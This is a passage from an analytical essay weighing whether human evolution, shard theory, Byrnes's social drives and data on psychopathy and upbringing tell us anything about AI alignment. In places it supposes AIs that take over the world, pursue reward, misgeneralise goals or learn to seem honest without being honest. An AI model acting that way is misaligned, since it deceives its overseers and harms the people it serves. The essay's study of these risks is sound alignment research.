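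Sotala argues that selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, for children and for making art, and that people still have them all. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things. He cites anthropologists' reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide during one study of the Ayoreo in Bolivia. He argues that contraception made it easier to choose other things over children, as people already did. He sees this as weak evidence for optimism, because an AI trained only to care about human values would have no competing desires to weigh against them.

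A commenter replied that reinforcement learning has shifting targets too. AlphaGo, which trained by playing against versions of itself, might learn a trick that beats weak opponents and drop it once its opponents all know the defence. The useful tactic changes, but the reward is still for winning. Similarly, dark moths did well in sooty cities because birds overlooked them, and pale moths did well in clean air for the same reason. Survival and reproduction explain both colour changes. In Sotala's breeding example, by contrast, his taste for pale moths came first and explains their fitness.

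Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas selection first rewards bacteria for making a toxin and later for not making it. This again seems to me a difference in tactics, because in both periods the bacteria that leave more descendants become more common.

The commenter's reply therefore holds up, and fitness remains a reasonable short description of what selection favoured.

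The infanticide figures don't support the objection either. A forager who could carry only one small child might have raised fewer survivors by trying to keep two, so the choice may well have served her fitness. That reasoning doesn't apply to a rich couple who could easily raise four children but have none. The commenter accepts that people have the same drives as ever, but those drives now have different results.

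Sotala accepts the weak conclusion and rejects only the claim that an AI's behaviour will depart unrecognisably from its training. But his own account still gives developers reason to worry. If a mind keeps whatever traits earned the reward, the maze program keeps its attraction to red. A developer who gives high marks to answers that are correct and sound confident selects for both qualities, even if they meant to select for only one.

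### Whether eight billion people count as a success

Cannell rejects the second step. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that the right measure of the result is the number of copies of human genes, and that by this measure humans outdo a typical great ape species by a factor of more than 10,000. He doesn't count people who choose to have no children as evidence against this, because in many species most individuals never reproduce. He adds that if intelligence usually led a species to stop breeding, archaeologists might have found ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants.

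His critics answer that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the population grows. TekhneMakre imagines two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of it slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A spreads through the whole species and gene B disappears, even if the species then dies out. Cannell replies that groups and species also compete, which favours defences against genes like A. TekhneMakre answers that competition within the species shaped human brains almost entirely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a long dispute about the levels at which selection acts, and some participants have argued for over forty years that it conflates several different questions.

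Even if total numbers were the right measure, they would be poor evidence about what people want. People developed farming and medicine mostly to eat better and stay alive, and a larger population followed. TekhneMakre argues that this kind of success doesn't count, because power is useful for almost any goal. People's choices once they are rich and safe are better evidence of their goals.

Cannell also sets a very low bar for alignment. He says that any real failure would end in the species' extinction, "or it wasn't an alignment failure, period." By that definition, no living species could be an example of failure, and anyone in the debate must belong to one. Cannell acknowledges this selection effect, which is why he brings up the missing ruins. But ruins would also be missing if species this intelligent rarely evolve.

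Cannell's low standard for success matters when he applies the comparison to AI. In the discussion of his essay, he said he would count a future with only a few million humans as a partial success for evolution. By that standard, an AI system that left a few million people alive and used the rest of the world for its own purposes would also be a partial success, but few developers would be satisfied with it.

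Cannell's optimism also depends on there being many AI systems. He argues that individual errors average out in a large population, so the whole can be well aligned even if hardly any member is. This works only if the errors point in different directions, and systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well make the same ones. He compares a single AI that suddenly took over to a medieval person who conquers the world by magic. He puts the chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well in terms of genetic fitness at 50% to 90%, which leaves a 10% to 50% chance of failure, though he considers a sudden takeover unlikely.

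### Traits, DNA and love of one's children

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) gives another argument against the second step. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and selection acts on units of heredity. Otherwise animals would pack every cell with spare copies of their DNA, which would take few resources, but human red blood cells get rid of their nuclei. Pessimists grant that people may want to pass on some of their traits, but ask whether they care about "genes, specifically". The essay answers that passing on traits is what propagating genes means. Most people want there to be many people like themselves in the future, and in that sense they are fairly well aligned with what selection favoured.

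Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (posted as So8res, 2022) had already proposed some tests of what people care about. Would you let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that was better at finding safe places with plenty of food? If your children could move their minds onto computers and give up their genomes, would that destroy most of what you value about them? Would you agree to die if something that spread your genes as effectively as possible took your place?

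The distinction between traits and DNA weakens the example of children on computers. Children who kept their personalities would keep many of their parents' traits, so a parent who didn't mind the change could still care about heredity in the sense that matters. The distinction weakens the other two examples less, because few people would give up scenery or their lives for more descendants, however one defines a gene.

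Wanting there to be many people like oneself is also different from wanting what selection favours. Almost any future with humans in it satisfies the first wish, even one in which a stranger's descendants replace your own, but selection favours traits that spread at the expense of alternatives. TekhneMakre reports feeling revulsion at the idea of a humanity made up only of TekhneMakre's copies, and most people would probably feel the same. Love of one's own children comes much closer to what selection favours, which supports the essay. A commenter on the essay says humans produce babies at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum possible.

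The essay suggests that people with a stronger urge to reproduce might have had fewer descendants, because they would have spent less time on the other pursuits that led to industry and a population boom. This is possible, but nobody knows how to test it.

Soares hopes it is uncontroversial that people don't maximise fitness. He knows many readers will dispute his further claim that if an AI valued human good only as much as people value fitness, the future would not be very good. He argues that two similar goals can lead to the same action when there are few options and to very different actions when there are many. On the savanna, parents who loved their children also protected their own genes. If children could one day live without genomes, parents would still love them but would no longer be preserving those genes. This is a reason to worry about partial alignment, but it depends on how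 the AI's goals differ from ours, which we can't learn from human parents.

### What birth rates can show

The United Nations put the world's fertility rate in 2024 at about 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population steady without migration. South Korea's rate was 0.75. Fertility rates have generally fallen as countries have become richer and contraception has become easier to get, which the third step of the argument predicts.

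But low averages don't show that people are failing by the standard of genetic fitness, because what counts is each person's share:

$$\text{relative fitness} = \frac{\text{a person's surviving offspring}}{\text{the population's average}}$$

If every family halves in size, nobody's relative fitness changes. In a country where women average 0.75 children, a woman with two has about 2.7 times the average. The telling fact is that so few people take advantage of this, although many could afford to. Sperm donation is a clearer case. A few men have fathered hundreds of children this way at little cost, but most men have no interest in trying. (If they all tried, there wouldn't be nearly enough recipients, so the easy gains exist only because the desire is rare.)

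Birth rates also depend on more than people's goals, since housing, work and the lack of a partner leave many people with fewer children than they wanted. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had children nor wanted any, so a large majority either had children or wanted them. Although birth rates are falling, the UN expects the world's population to grow from about 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s before it starts to shrink.

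Some commenters on Cannell's essay expect selection to correct the mismatch as people who love having children gradually replace those who don't. It might over enough generations, but technology changes much faster, and people may alter their own genes or stop relying on them first. AI developers can retrain a model in weeks, so they are better placed to correct a mismatch, as long as they notice it and still control the model.

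### Estimating the effect on both conclusions

The relevance formula shows how differently the human case bears on the two conclusions. The observation that humans don't aim at fitness has probability $a$ if the claim is true, $b$ if it is false and $c$ if evolution is irrelevant to the claim. All the inputs below, including the relevance $r$, are judgements.

| Claim | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Effective ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
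|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some selection process can yield a mind that doesn't want what it was selected for | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | – | 19 | 95% |
| AI training can do so | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 66% |
| AI training almost always does so | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 52% |

For the general claim, $r$ is 1 because human evolution is a selection process. The 0.05 allows for the chance that Sotala or *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is right about how to describe the human case. For the claim that AI training can miss its target, $r$ is 0.5 because it may be enough that evolution and training both favor whatever gets results. The claim that training almost always misses its target requires the two processes to share whatever makes misses common. They work very differently, so an $r$ of 0.15 seems generous enough.

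The high value of $c$ greatly weakens the evidence. We would expect humans not to aim at fitness even if evolution had nothing in common with AI training, because a small genome can hardly specify such an abstract goal and our ancestors had no concept of it. Language models learn from text that discusses their developers' intentions at length, so they don't face the same obstacle.

For the strong conclusion, $b$ matters as much as relevance. If training didn't almost always miss its target, it might still miss half the time, and a single case like humans is weak evidence for telling those possibilities apart. With $b$ at 0.5, the ratio would be only 1.9 even if $r$ were 1. A pessimist could make the example stronger evidence by arguing that the realistic alternative is for training to miss rarely. With $b$ at 0.1 and $r$ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.8 and a 50% estimate rises to 64%.

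One commenter on Cannell's essay declined to give a general probability that a trained AI would fail catastrophically at its objective without special precautions, because it depends on the learning algorithm. For the algorithms they expected developers to use, the commenter guessed about 50%, and thought Soares's figure was perhaps above 90%. The commenter didn't think human evolution could help settle the difference, because it is too unlike those algorithms.

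## Human value learning: the argument that alignment is tractable

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope base their argument on the fact that ordinary brains come to care about things outside themselves, rather than on a goal that human evolution failed to produce, as the pessimists do.

Turner published the argument in July 2022 and credited Pope with the idea behind it. Alignment researchers had long discussed the practice problem of designing an AI that fills the world with diamonds. The AI has to want real diamonds, not just tamper with the camera that counts them, and it has to keep wanting them after it learns new physics. Most proposals, like Turner's own earlier work, began from idealised mathematical agents. Turner came to think that researchers should first look for minds that already care about diamonds. Some people do, and their genes and experience together produced that caring, so a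 complete causal account of it must exist even if nobody knows it yet, whereas there is no guarantee that a newly invented design could produce it.

The same reasoning applies to people who care about dogs or strangers. These are better examples than diamonds because, as one reader objected, hardly anyone values diamonds for their chemistry. People want them as a scarce symbol of wealth, and marketing taught them to. But suppose a dog owner had to choose between a button that makes the dog happy but convinces the owner it is sad, and a button that does the reverse. Most owners would choose the one that makes the dog happy. An AI that made the same kind of choice about its users would have no reason to fake its results, which is a large part of what alignment researchers want.

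Turner also imagines an alien who reports that some computers made of protein, a description that fits people, have ended up with human values. Alignment researchers would surely want to know how that happened before doing anything else. Turner accepts that the process may be too messy to understand, but thinks the evidence for this is surprisingly weak.

Turner wants to understand human value learning well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds and then, after a small change, one that presses green buttons instead. Turner does not argue that because alignment "works" for people and dogs, it will probably work for an AI slightly smarter than people. The argument is therefore mainly advice about what to study, and it supports optimism only to the extent that the study is likely to succeed and its results are likely to carry over to AI.

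### What genes can specify

Turner expects the results to carry over mainly because of the claim in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes, like AI developers, can't know in advance where a learned concept will be stored. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is during training, but nobody can tell beforehand which of its parameters will hold the concept, so nobody can write code that will find it and attach a reward to it. Similarly, a child learns concepts such as "my family" or "death" after birth, and no gene can specify exactly where in the brain they will end up. Genes can wire a detector to the nerve cells of the eye, which are in predictable places, so that a cute face triggers a reward. But Turner infers that genes can't build a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about helping a friend.

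If that is right, crude built-in rewards and ordinary experience are enough to make people love their families. This would be good news for AI developers, whose rewards are also crude. It would also be good news if Turner were wrong and genes reached learned concepts by a method engineers could copy, but bad news if engineers couldn't copy it. Turner first gave a 4% chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought, raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, and later lowered it to 3%, partly because of an old dispute about whether chicks' pecking is innate. Konrad Lorenz thought it was, but a critic cited research that traced it to movements the chicks had made inside the egg.

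People born blind provide some of the evidence. Their brains develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. They also never get the reward of seeing a smile. Yet as far as Turner can tell, they are no less likely to care about others, which suggests that caring can survive the loss of many normal rewards.

But blind children still hear voices, and their parents still hold them. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's built-in drives might apply to AI, thinks people have innate detectors for speech sounds and soft touch as well as for faces and ways of walking. If so, blindness shows that caring doesn't depend on any one visual detector, but not that it would develop in a system that starts with none of these detectors, such as a language model.

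A later commenter on Turner's essay describes a way around the obstacle. Old parts of the brain control bodily reactions such as fear, and newer parts learn partly by predicting those reactions. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the old fear circuits, because the learned concept has become connected to the built-in reaction, even though no gene specified where in the brain the concept would be. Turner replied that some of this probably happens, but knew of no evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

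*The heritability of human values* (2022), by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, uses behaviour genetics to criticise Turner and Pope's picture. But values can be partly heritable without genes specifying each one, since genes might make company more rewarding for one person than for another. One participant in the discussion of Miller's piece guessed that describing the brain's reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. That would leave much for experience to supply, but a few thousand lines could still contain something necessary for kindness.

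### Whether care survives a difference in power

Many alignment researchers had already thought about human kindness and concluded that it wouldn't carry over to AI. People are roughly equal in power, so those who mistreat others tend to face retaliation. Their care for animals, which can't retaliate, is inconsistent. A family may pay for surgery on its dog but still eat factory-farmed pork. Someone who had been able since childhood to settle every conflict by destroying the other side might not be kind at all.

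Pope answers that nobody understands the mechanism well enough to draw this conclusion. No bird can lift a ton, but flying machines that use the same aerodynamic principles can. Some people, such as committed vegans, do care about creatures that have almost no power over them, and researchers could find out how they came to care. Developers don't need a method that would make everybody care this way, because they choose which minds to build.

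The flight analogy supports Pope less than it seems to. Engineers could scale up the principles of bird flight because they could test the effect of each departure from the bird's design, and nobody can yet do the same with kindness. Pope's demand for a detailed understanding of the mechanism also applies to both sides. Without that understanding, nobody can be sure that the mechanism would fail in a very powerful mind, but there is also little reason to trust that it would work.

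Yudkowsky accepts that a kind person might remain kind with far greater power. Carlsmith describes an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being stuck inside a computer run by extremely slow aliens, whose society he would like to change. Yudkowsky granted that Fridman was presumably nice and wouldn't slaughter them all on his way out. Carlsmith thinks this niceness involves giving some weight to what others want, even when they want very different things. Yudkowsky objects that such niceness is "very contingent and specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures".

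### Kindness as an accident of ancestry

Yudkowsky and Soares explain this objection in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They guess that humans evolved to imagine themselves as somebody else because our ancestors had to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Other people's brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain to use as a model. In their account, we also feel some of what we imagine others feeling, so we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI has no human body and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people from scratch, and it may learn to predict their pain without sharing any of it.

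Yudkowsky and Soares think other accidents of evolution and culture mattered too. Our ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to work out explicitly whom to help, and their feelings for friends, lovers and relatives blurred into general goodwill. Aliens who were better at mathematics at that stage might have evolved one instinct for relatives who share half their genes and a weaker one for those who share an eighth, and might deal with everyone else by explicit agreement. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit the Christian belief that God made all human beings with an important role in ending most slavery, and they doubt that people would have reached the same point whatever their history. They don't expect an AI raised like a child to become a good citizen, because a different species would have reacted differently to the same events. They would be sad but not shocked to learn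 that only 1% of alien species care about outsiders, and they think such care is much less likely still in an AI trained on text and artificial problems.

Turner replies that explaining why a trait evolved doesn't explain how it works. Brains that learn to care may have evolved for some odd reason, but they now exist and people can study them. To make an AI kind, engineers need to copy only the mechanism, not the evolutionary pressures that produced it, just as the Wright brothers didn't have to re-evolve birds to build an aeroplane.

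This answers the claim that kindness wouldn't evolve again, but Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly predicting what will happen if companies carry on as they are, while Turner and Pope propose producing kindness on purpose. Engineers might be able to copy kindness even if it first arose by accident.

The toe example is harder to answer because it is also a claim about the mechanism. If people feel for others by using their own similar brains as models, engineers who wanted to copy this would have to build an AI with something like human feelings, perhaps including pain. Yudkowsky and Soares call their story oversimplified. Only research on brains, the kind Turner recommends, can show whether it is roughly right.

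They also compare expecting kindness from an AI to expecting blood in a robot arm. Human arms need blood for reasons that don't apply to metal and motors. But a robot arm can still lift a cup without blood, so the comparison leaves open whether an AI could care about people through a mechanism that humans don't have.

### Shard theory

Turner and Pope explain the mechanism with shard theory. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), described the theory as a view of alignment that focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. A shard is an influence on decisions, built up by past rewards, that becomes active in certain situations.

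*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. When you see a friend smile, your brain's reward system responds, and the thoughts that led to that moment, such as deciding to visit or to tell a joke, become more likely in similar situations. After many such moments, you have a friendship shard that favours plans involving your friend. According to the theory, this shard is usually about the friend rather than the pleasant feeling. The theory also holds that an adult's values consist of many shards that compete to influence plans.

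If AI training works in the same way, a model won't necessarily come to want reward for its own sake, and developers could shape its values by choosing what to reward and when. Lawrence Chan, a fairly sceptical reviewer, summarised the theory in nine theses, which *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* lists. Two of them are that developers can reliably shape an AI's final values by changing the schedule of rewards, and that goal misgeneralisation isn't a problem for alignment. The story about the smiling friend falls far short of establishing either, since a person whose friends smile at flattery could end up with a flattery shard.

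The theory also fits people only partly. According to *Shard Theory*, a comparison with psychology and neuroscience, the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to associate a situation with a reward. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make people's learned values depend less on particular situations. For example, somebody who reads an argument against eating meat may change what they order in every restaurant without having been rewarded in any of them.

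In the essay *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge gives more weight to language. Millidge argues that human values are mainly concepts, such as "fairness", that people learn through words, much as a language model learns from text, and that rewards help connect these concepts to behaviour. Millidge considers the central idea true but expects many of the details to be wrong. A model trained on human writing already has much of the raw material for human values if they are mostly linguistic, but it lacks the most important part if they grow mostly from rewards such as a friend's smile.

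Models that reason in words before answering give researchers a partial view of how they make decisions. A commenter on *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* argues that shard theory describes current language models fairly well but is "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to smarter ones. A more reflective AI might resolve the competition among its shards in favour of a single goal, or come to understand reward accurately and begin to pursue it.

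Turner's group has meanwhile moved towards tools for controlling models. MATS's *Team Shard*, a page from a training programme for alignment researchers, lists among the group's main results steering vectors, which are numbers added to a model's internal activity while it runs to change its behaviour. The group has also developed ways to confine what a model learns to chosen parts of the network and to remove unwanted abilities. These tools may be useful, but none of them shows how to make an AI care about anyone. The page still lists a firmer mathematical basis for shard theory as future work.

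### Byrnes's search for the social drives

Byrnes starts with the built-in rewards that shard theory mostly takes for granted. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a part that steers, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning part starts out more or less random. The steering part contains innate drives, which make food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant. The difficulty, which Turner described, is that a fixed circuit in the brainstem has to respond to a learned thought such as "my friend is sad".

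Byrnes has sketched a circuit that might do this, and in *Social drives 1* (2025) he divides its effects into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person's feelings in general | The other person's feelings about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you enjoy their pleasure and dislike their suffering | Approval Reward: you enjoy their good opinion of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you enjoy their suffering | Provocation Reward: you enjoy upsetting them |

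Byrnes would like to give an AI only the two rewards for friends, sympathy and Approval Reward. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he warns that sympathy alone could be disastrous, because an AI that wanted only to increase human pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. In people, Approval Reward counters this by making them proud of being honest and respecting what others want. He doesn't know how strong each reward would have to be.

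Byrnes also discusses at length whether decent motives can survive unequal power, and argues both sides. He avoids lying partly because he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could be certain of not getting caught, so the same motive might not restrain it. But he also readily disagrees with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, which suggests that he cares more about being honest than about what they think. People also try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, even though a cartoon character can't catch them misbehaving. Byrnes concludes that some decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

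To show what the right way might be, Byrnes describes a man called Bob who becomes a proud wine expert, perhaps because people he admires are impressed by wine experts, or perhaps because he loves wine. An AI that began by wanting the approval of particular people would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because seeming honest earns their approval. Byrnes would rather begin with a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things, which he believes grew into his own pride in honesty. He admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would have thought of this. That supports Turner's advice to look at people, but one man's account of his own motives is weak evidence for a theory of how honesty develops.

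In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes says human social instincts show that such a plan could work in principle, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. His biggest worry is that these instincts have good effects only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives in a human society with some balance of power. He also found applying his neuroscience to alignment much harder than doing the neuroscience, partly because questions about the brain are guaranteed to have an answer, while the alignment problem may not have one. Turner's guarantee therefore applies to how people come to care, but not to whether engineers can make a powerful AI care in the same way.

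The neuroscience isn't settled either. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier essay on social drives, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. He now plans to study why personalities differ, hoping to learn which innate settings produce people who tell unwelcome truths. His favourite plan is to build an AI that wants to understand the dangers of superintelligence and explain them frankly to people, but he says he hates this plan and expects it to fail. All of this work concerns a future AI that learns much as a brain does, so even complete success might not apply to language models.

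### The four conditions applied to kindness

Past attempts to engineer something that nature already does went faster when engineers could separate the function from the organism, understood the mechanism, had a substitute resource and could easily measure success.

The relevant rewards are partly separable from the rest of the brain. If they fit into a few thousand lines of code, engineers might be able to copy them and leave out hunger and jealousy. But Byrnes suspects that an AI without spite might be worse at imagining how a spiteful person feels, which could interfere with its sympathy. In the discussion of *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien*, he says he thinks sociopaths have very weak sympathy and approval rewards. If he is right, a normal upbringing isn't enough without the right rewards, and copying the learning without those rewards would leave out the part that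 matters.

Researchers do not understand how humans learn values. Shard theory, Millidge's account and Byrnes's circuit differ on how much rewards and language each contribute. All three are sketches, and nobody has used any of them to build a system that reliably cares about people.

Human writing may serve as a substitute resource for language models, which learn from so much of it. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says this gives models a fairly good grasp of human values before any further training. Good con artists also understand human values, so the text helps models understand people but may or may not help them care about people. Developers have other advantages over parents. They can repeat the same training thousands of times with small changes, and they can choose whose approval an AI seeks, whereas parents can't choose which friends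 a teenager admires.

Kindness in an AI is hard to measure, because kind answers in tests don't show that the AI would stay kind if it had nothing to fear from anyone. Training on such answers could even produce the wrong motive, as in Byrnes's example of an AI that learns to seem honest.

The closest match among the earlier cases is the general molecular assembler, which still doesn't exist. Neural networks are a more hopeful comparison because researchers got them to work without fully understanding the brain, but anyone could easily check whether a network recognised a picture.

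### How much the argument should change an estimate

Kind people prove that a physical learning process can produce a mind that cares about others for their own sake, including some who can do nothing in return. Whether AI training could be made to do so, and whether developers will manage it in time, depends on how much of the human process carries over. The relevance formula gives a rough idea of the difference. As before, the inputs are judgements:

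| Claim | $r$ | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Effective ratio | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some form of AI training can produce a mind that cares about people | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Developers will find such a method before they need it, and it will work reliably | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 51% |

The relevance is 0.3 because AI training is similar to lifetime learning, but there is a real chance that kindness depends on innate rewards or humanlike feelings that current AI lacks. $b$ is low for the claim that some form of training can work, because if the two processes shared the causes that matter, kind people would be very surprising in a world where no training could produce a caring AI. $b$ is high for the claim that developers will succeed in time, because kind people would exist whether or not a company finished the research before it built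 something dangerous.

Neither row should change Yudkowsky's estimate much, since he already accepts that alignment is possible in principle. Someone who doubted that a machine could ever care about people should update more. A tested account of how children come to care would be much more informative than further examples of kind adults, because it would show which parts of the process an AI needs. $r$ would rise a great deal if those parts were a few simple rewards that also worked in an artificial network, and would fall close to zero if they included a human body and decades of living among equals.

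## How reliably upbringing, breeding and bodies produce cooperation

The existence of kind adults shows that a learning process can produce minds that care about others, but an engineer also needs to know how often the process fails. A method that works nine times in ten is good enough for training puppies but not for software that runs a power grid. Researchers have measured success rates, or something close to them, for people, animals bred to be friendly, and the cells of a single body.

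### How common psychopathy is

Psychopathy is probably the best-studied way a person can grow up without much concern for others. Psychologists use the term for a personality with little remorse, shallow emotions and a readiness to deceive people. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopaths.

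Rates in individual samples ranged from 0% to 21%, partly because researchers measured psychopathy in different ways. The standard clinical checklist has 20 items, and a person usually needs at least 30 points out of 40 to count as a psychopath. Studies that used this checklist or a version of it gave a combined rate of 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 3.7%. Studies that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4%. The rate was 7.9% for men and 2.9% for women. It was also much higher among staff of companies and professional organisations than in community samples (12.9% against 1.9%), though the figure for organisations is based on only 668 people.

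Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary. The checklist's designers tested it on prisoners, and it gives points for juvenile delinquency and breaking parole, so a callous person who stays out of trouble may score too low. Probably between 1% and 5% of adults have a severe lack of concern for others. Far more people sometimes treat others badly, because people with ordinary personalities also cheat, bully and join in massacres.

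### What heritability says about learning

If people learn to care, as Turner and Pope argue, it may seem odd that differences in callousness are strongly genetic. Researchers estimate genetic influence by comparing identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple version of the calculation is

$$h^2 = 2\,(r_{\text{identical}} - r_{\text{fraternal}})$$

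Here $h^2$ is heritability and each $r$ is the correlation between twins of that kind. If the correlations were 0.7 for identical twins and 0.4 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.6, so genetic differences would account for 60% of the variation among the children studied.

*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) analysed mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16 on traits such as lack of guilt and indifference to other people's feelings. Genes accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's starting level of these traits and 43.6% of the variation in how that level changed afterwards. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (Hur and Rushton, 2007) estimated the heritability of kindness at 55%, using mothers' ratings of 514 pairs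 of South Korean twins aged two to nine.

Heritability looks much lower when researchers watch what people do than when they rely on reports. *Genetic and environmental influences on structure of the social brain in childhood* cites estimates of 60% to 69% from parents' reports on seven-year-olds, but it also cites an experiment on children aged seven to nine that found no significant genetic influence on whether they would compensate someone else. In the trust game, players decide how much money to send to a stranger, who may send some back. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* gives heritabilities for this game of 10% among American twins and 20% among Swedish ones. Parents' reports may inflate the estimate because a mother may think her identical twins are more alike than they are, while a single round of a game may lower it because someone may not play as they usually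 would.

Heritability measures how much of the difference between people in one population, under the conditions that population lives in, comes from genes. Even a figure of 76.5% would not mean that genes supply three quarters of a person's kindness. If every child in a school received exactly the same Portuguese lessons, all the remaining differences in vocabulary would come from genes. Heritability would then be 100%, although the children had learned every word. Similarly, if engineers trained ten networks of different designs on identical text, all the differences between the networks would come from their designs, although the text had supplied all their information about the world.

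The high heritability of callousness suggests that swapping one ordinary home for another changes it only modestly. This is good news about reliability, since parents wouldn't need to do anything very precise. High heritability also fits Byrnes's view that sociopaths have unusually weak innate social rewards.

Upbringing still matters, even for highly heritable traits. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of early conduct problems, describes a study of identical twins whose parents treated them differently. The twin treated more harshly tended to be more aggressive and more callous, and the twin shown less warmth tended to be more callous. Genes can't explain those differences, though a difficult child may provoke harsh treatment. Adoption studies also help separate genes from upbringing. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* summarises research on 561 adopted children,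 in which a biological mother's fearlessness predicted callous behaviour in a toddler she hadn't raised, but very positive parenting by the adoptive mother reduced that risk.

Similar callous behaviour may also have different causes. *The nature and nurture of primary and secondary callous–unemotional traits* (Tomlinson, Pezzoli and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that callous children with little anxiety are callous mostly for genetic reasons, while anxious ones have become callous in response to adversity such as abuse. If that is right, one treatment is unlikely to suit both groups.

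### Children who grew up in institutions

Twin studies mostly compare families within a fairly normal range, but the Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied children raised far outside it. In 2001 researchers began studying 136 young children abandoned at or soon after birth and living in six Romanian institutions. The institutions fed and housed them, but each carer had far too many children to give any one much attention. The researchers drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster families, which the project recruited and supported, and 68 to care as usual. Romanian authorities made all later decisions about where the children lived, and the study kept no child in an institution for its own purposes.

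*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* combines 7,088 observations up to age 18. The effects below are in standard deviations, so an effect of 0.5 would move an average child past about 69% of the comparison group.

| Outcome | Effect of assignment to foster care | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.39 higher | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Withdrawal from carers (reactive attachment disorder) | 0.61 lower | 0.39 to 0.81 |
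| Indiscriminate friendliness to strangers | 0.35 lower | 0.15 to 0.56 |
| Anxiety, depression and similar problems | 0.22 lower | 0.03 to 0.42 |
| Aggression, rule-breaking and similar problems | 0.15 lower | 0.32 lower to 0.05 higher |

Foster care had its largest effect on how children related to their caregivers. Its overall effect on aggression and rule-breaking was not statistically significant, although a benefit appeared in adolescence. These results probably understate the value of a family, because the study compares the groups as originally assigned. By age 18, all but 13 of the children assigned to care as usual had also moved to families, and 37 of the 65 in the foster group had left their first foster family.

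The project's evidence on callousness is weaker. *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) assessed 95 of the children at about age 12, along with 50 who had never lived in an institution. Children who had lived in institutions were more callous on average. Among boys, those assigned to foster care were less callous than those assigned to care as usual, and the difference seemed to depend on how well carers responded to a child's distress, not on how warm they were. But according to a later review, *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, the average scores of the two assigned groups did not differ significantly when boys and girls were combined. The groups did differ in how many children scored above a cut-off, which was 7.2 times as common in care as usual.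 The findings need repeating before anyone relies on them, because they depend on the cut-off and on one sex, in a sample of 95.

The twin studies and the Bucharest project are consistent if human development tolerates ordinary variation well and extreme deprivation badly. Nearly every child in the twin studies had somebody who responded when they cried. A language model's training is much further from a normal human upbringing than a Romanian institution was, so how reliably ordinary families raise cooperative children is a poor guide to how reliably that training produces cooperative models.

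### How people treat those in their power

A powerful AI might not have to fear retaliation, so it would be useful to know how people behave when they don't have to fear it. But the most famous experiments on power are among the least reliable.

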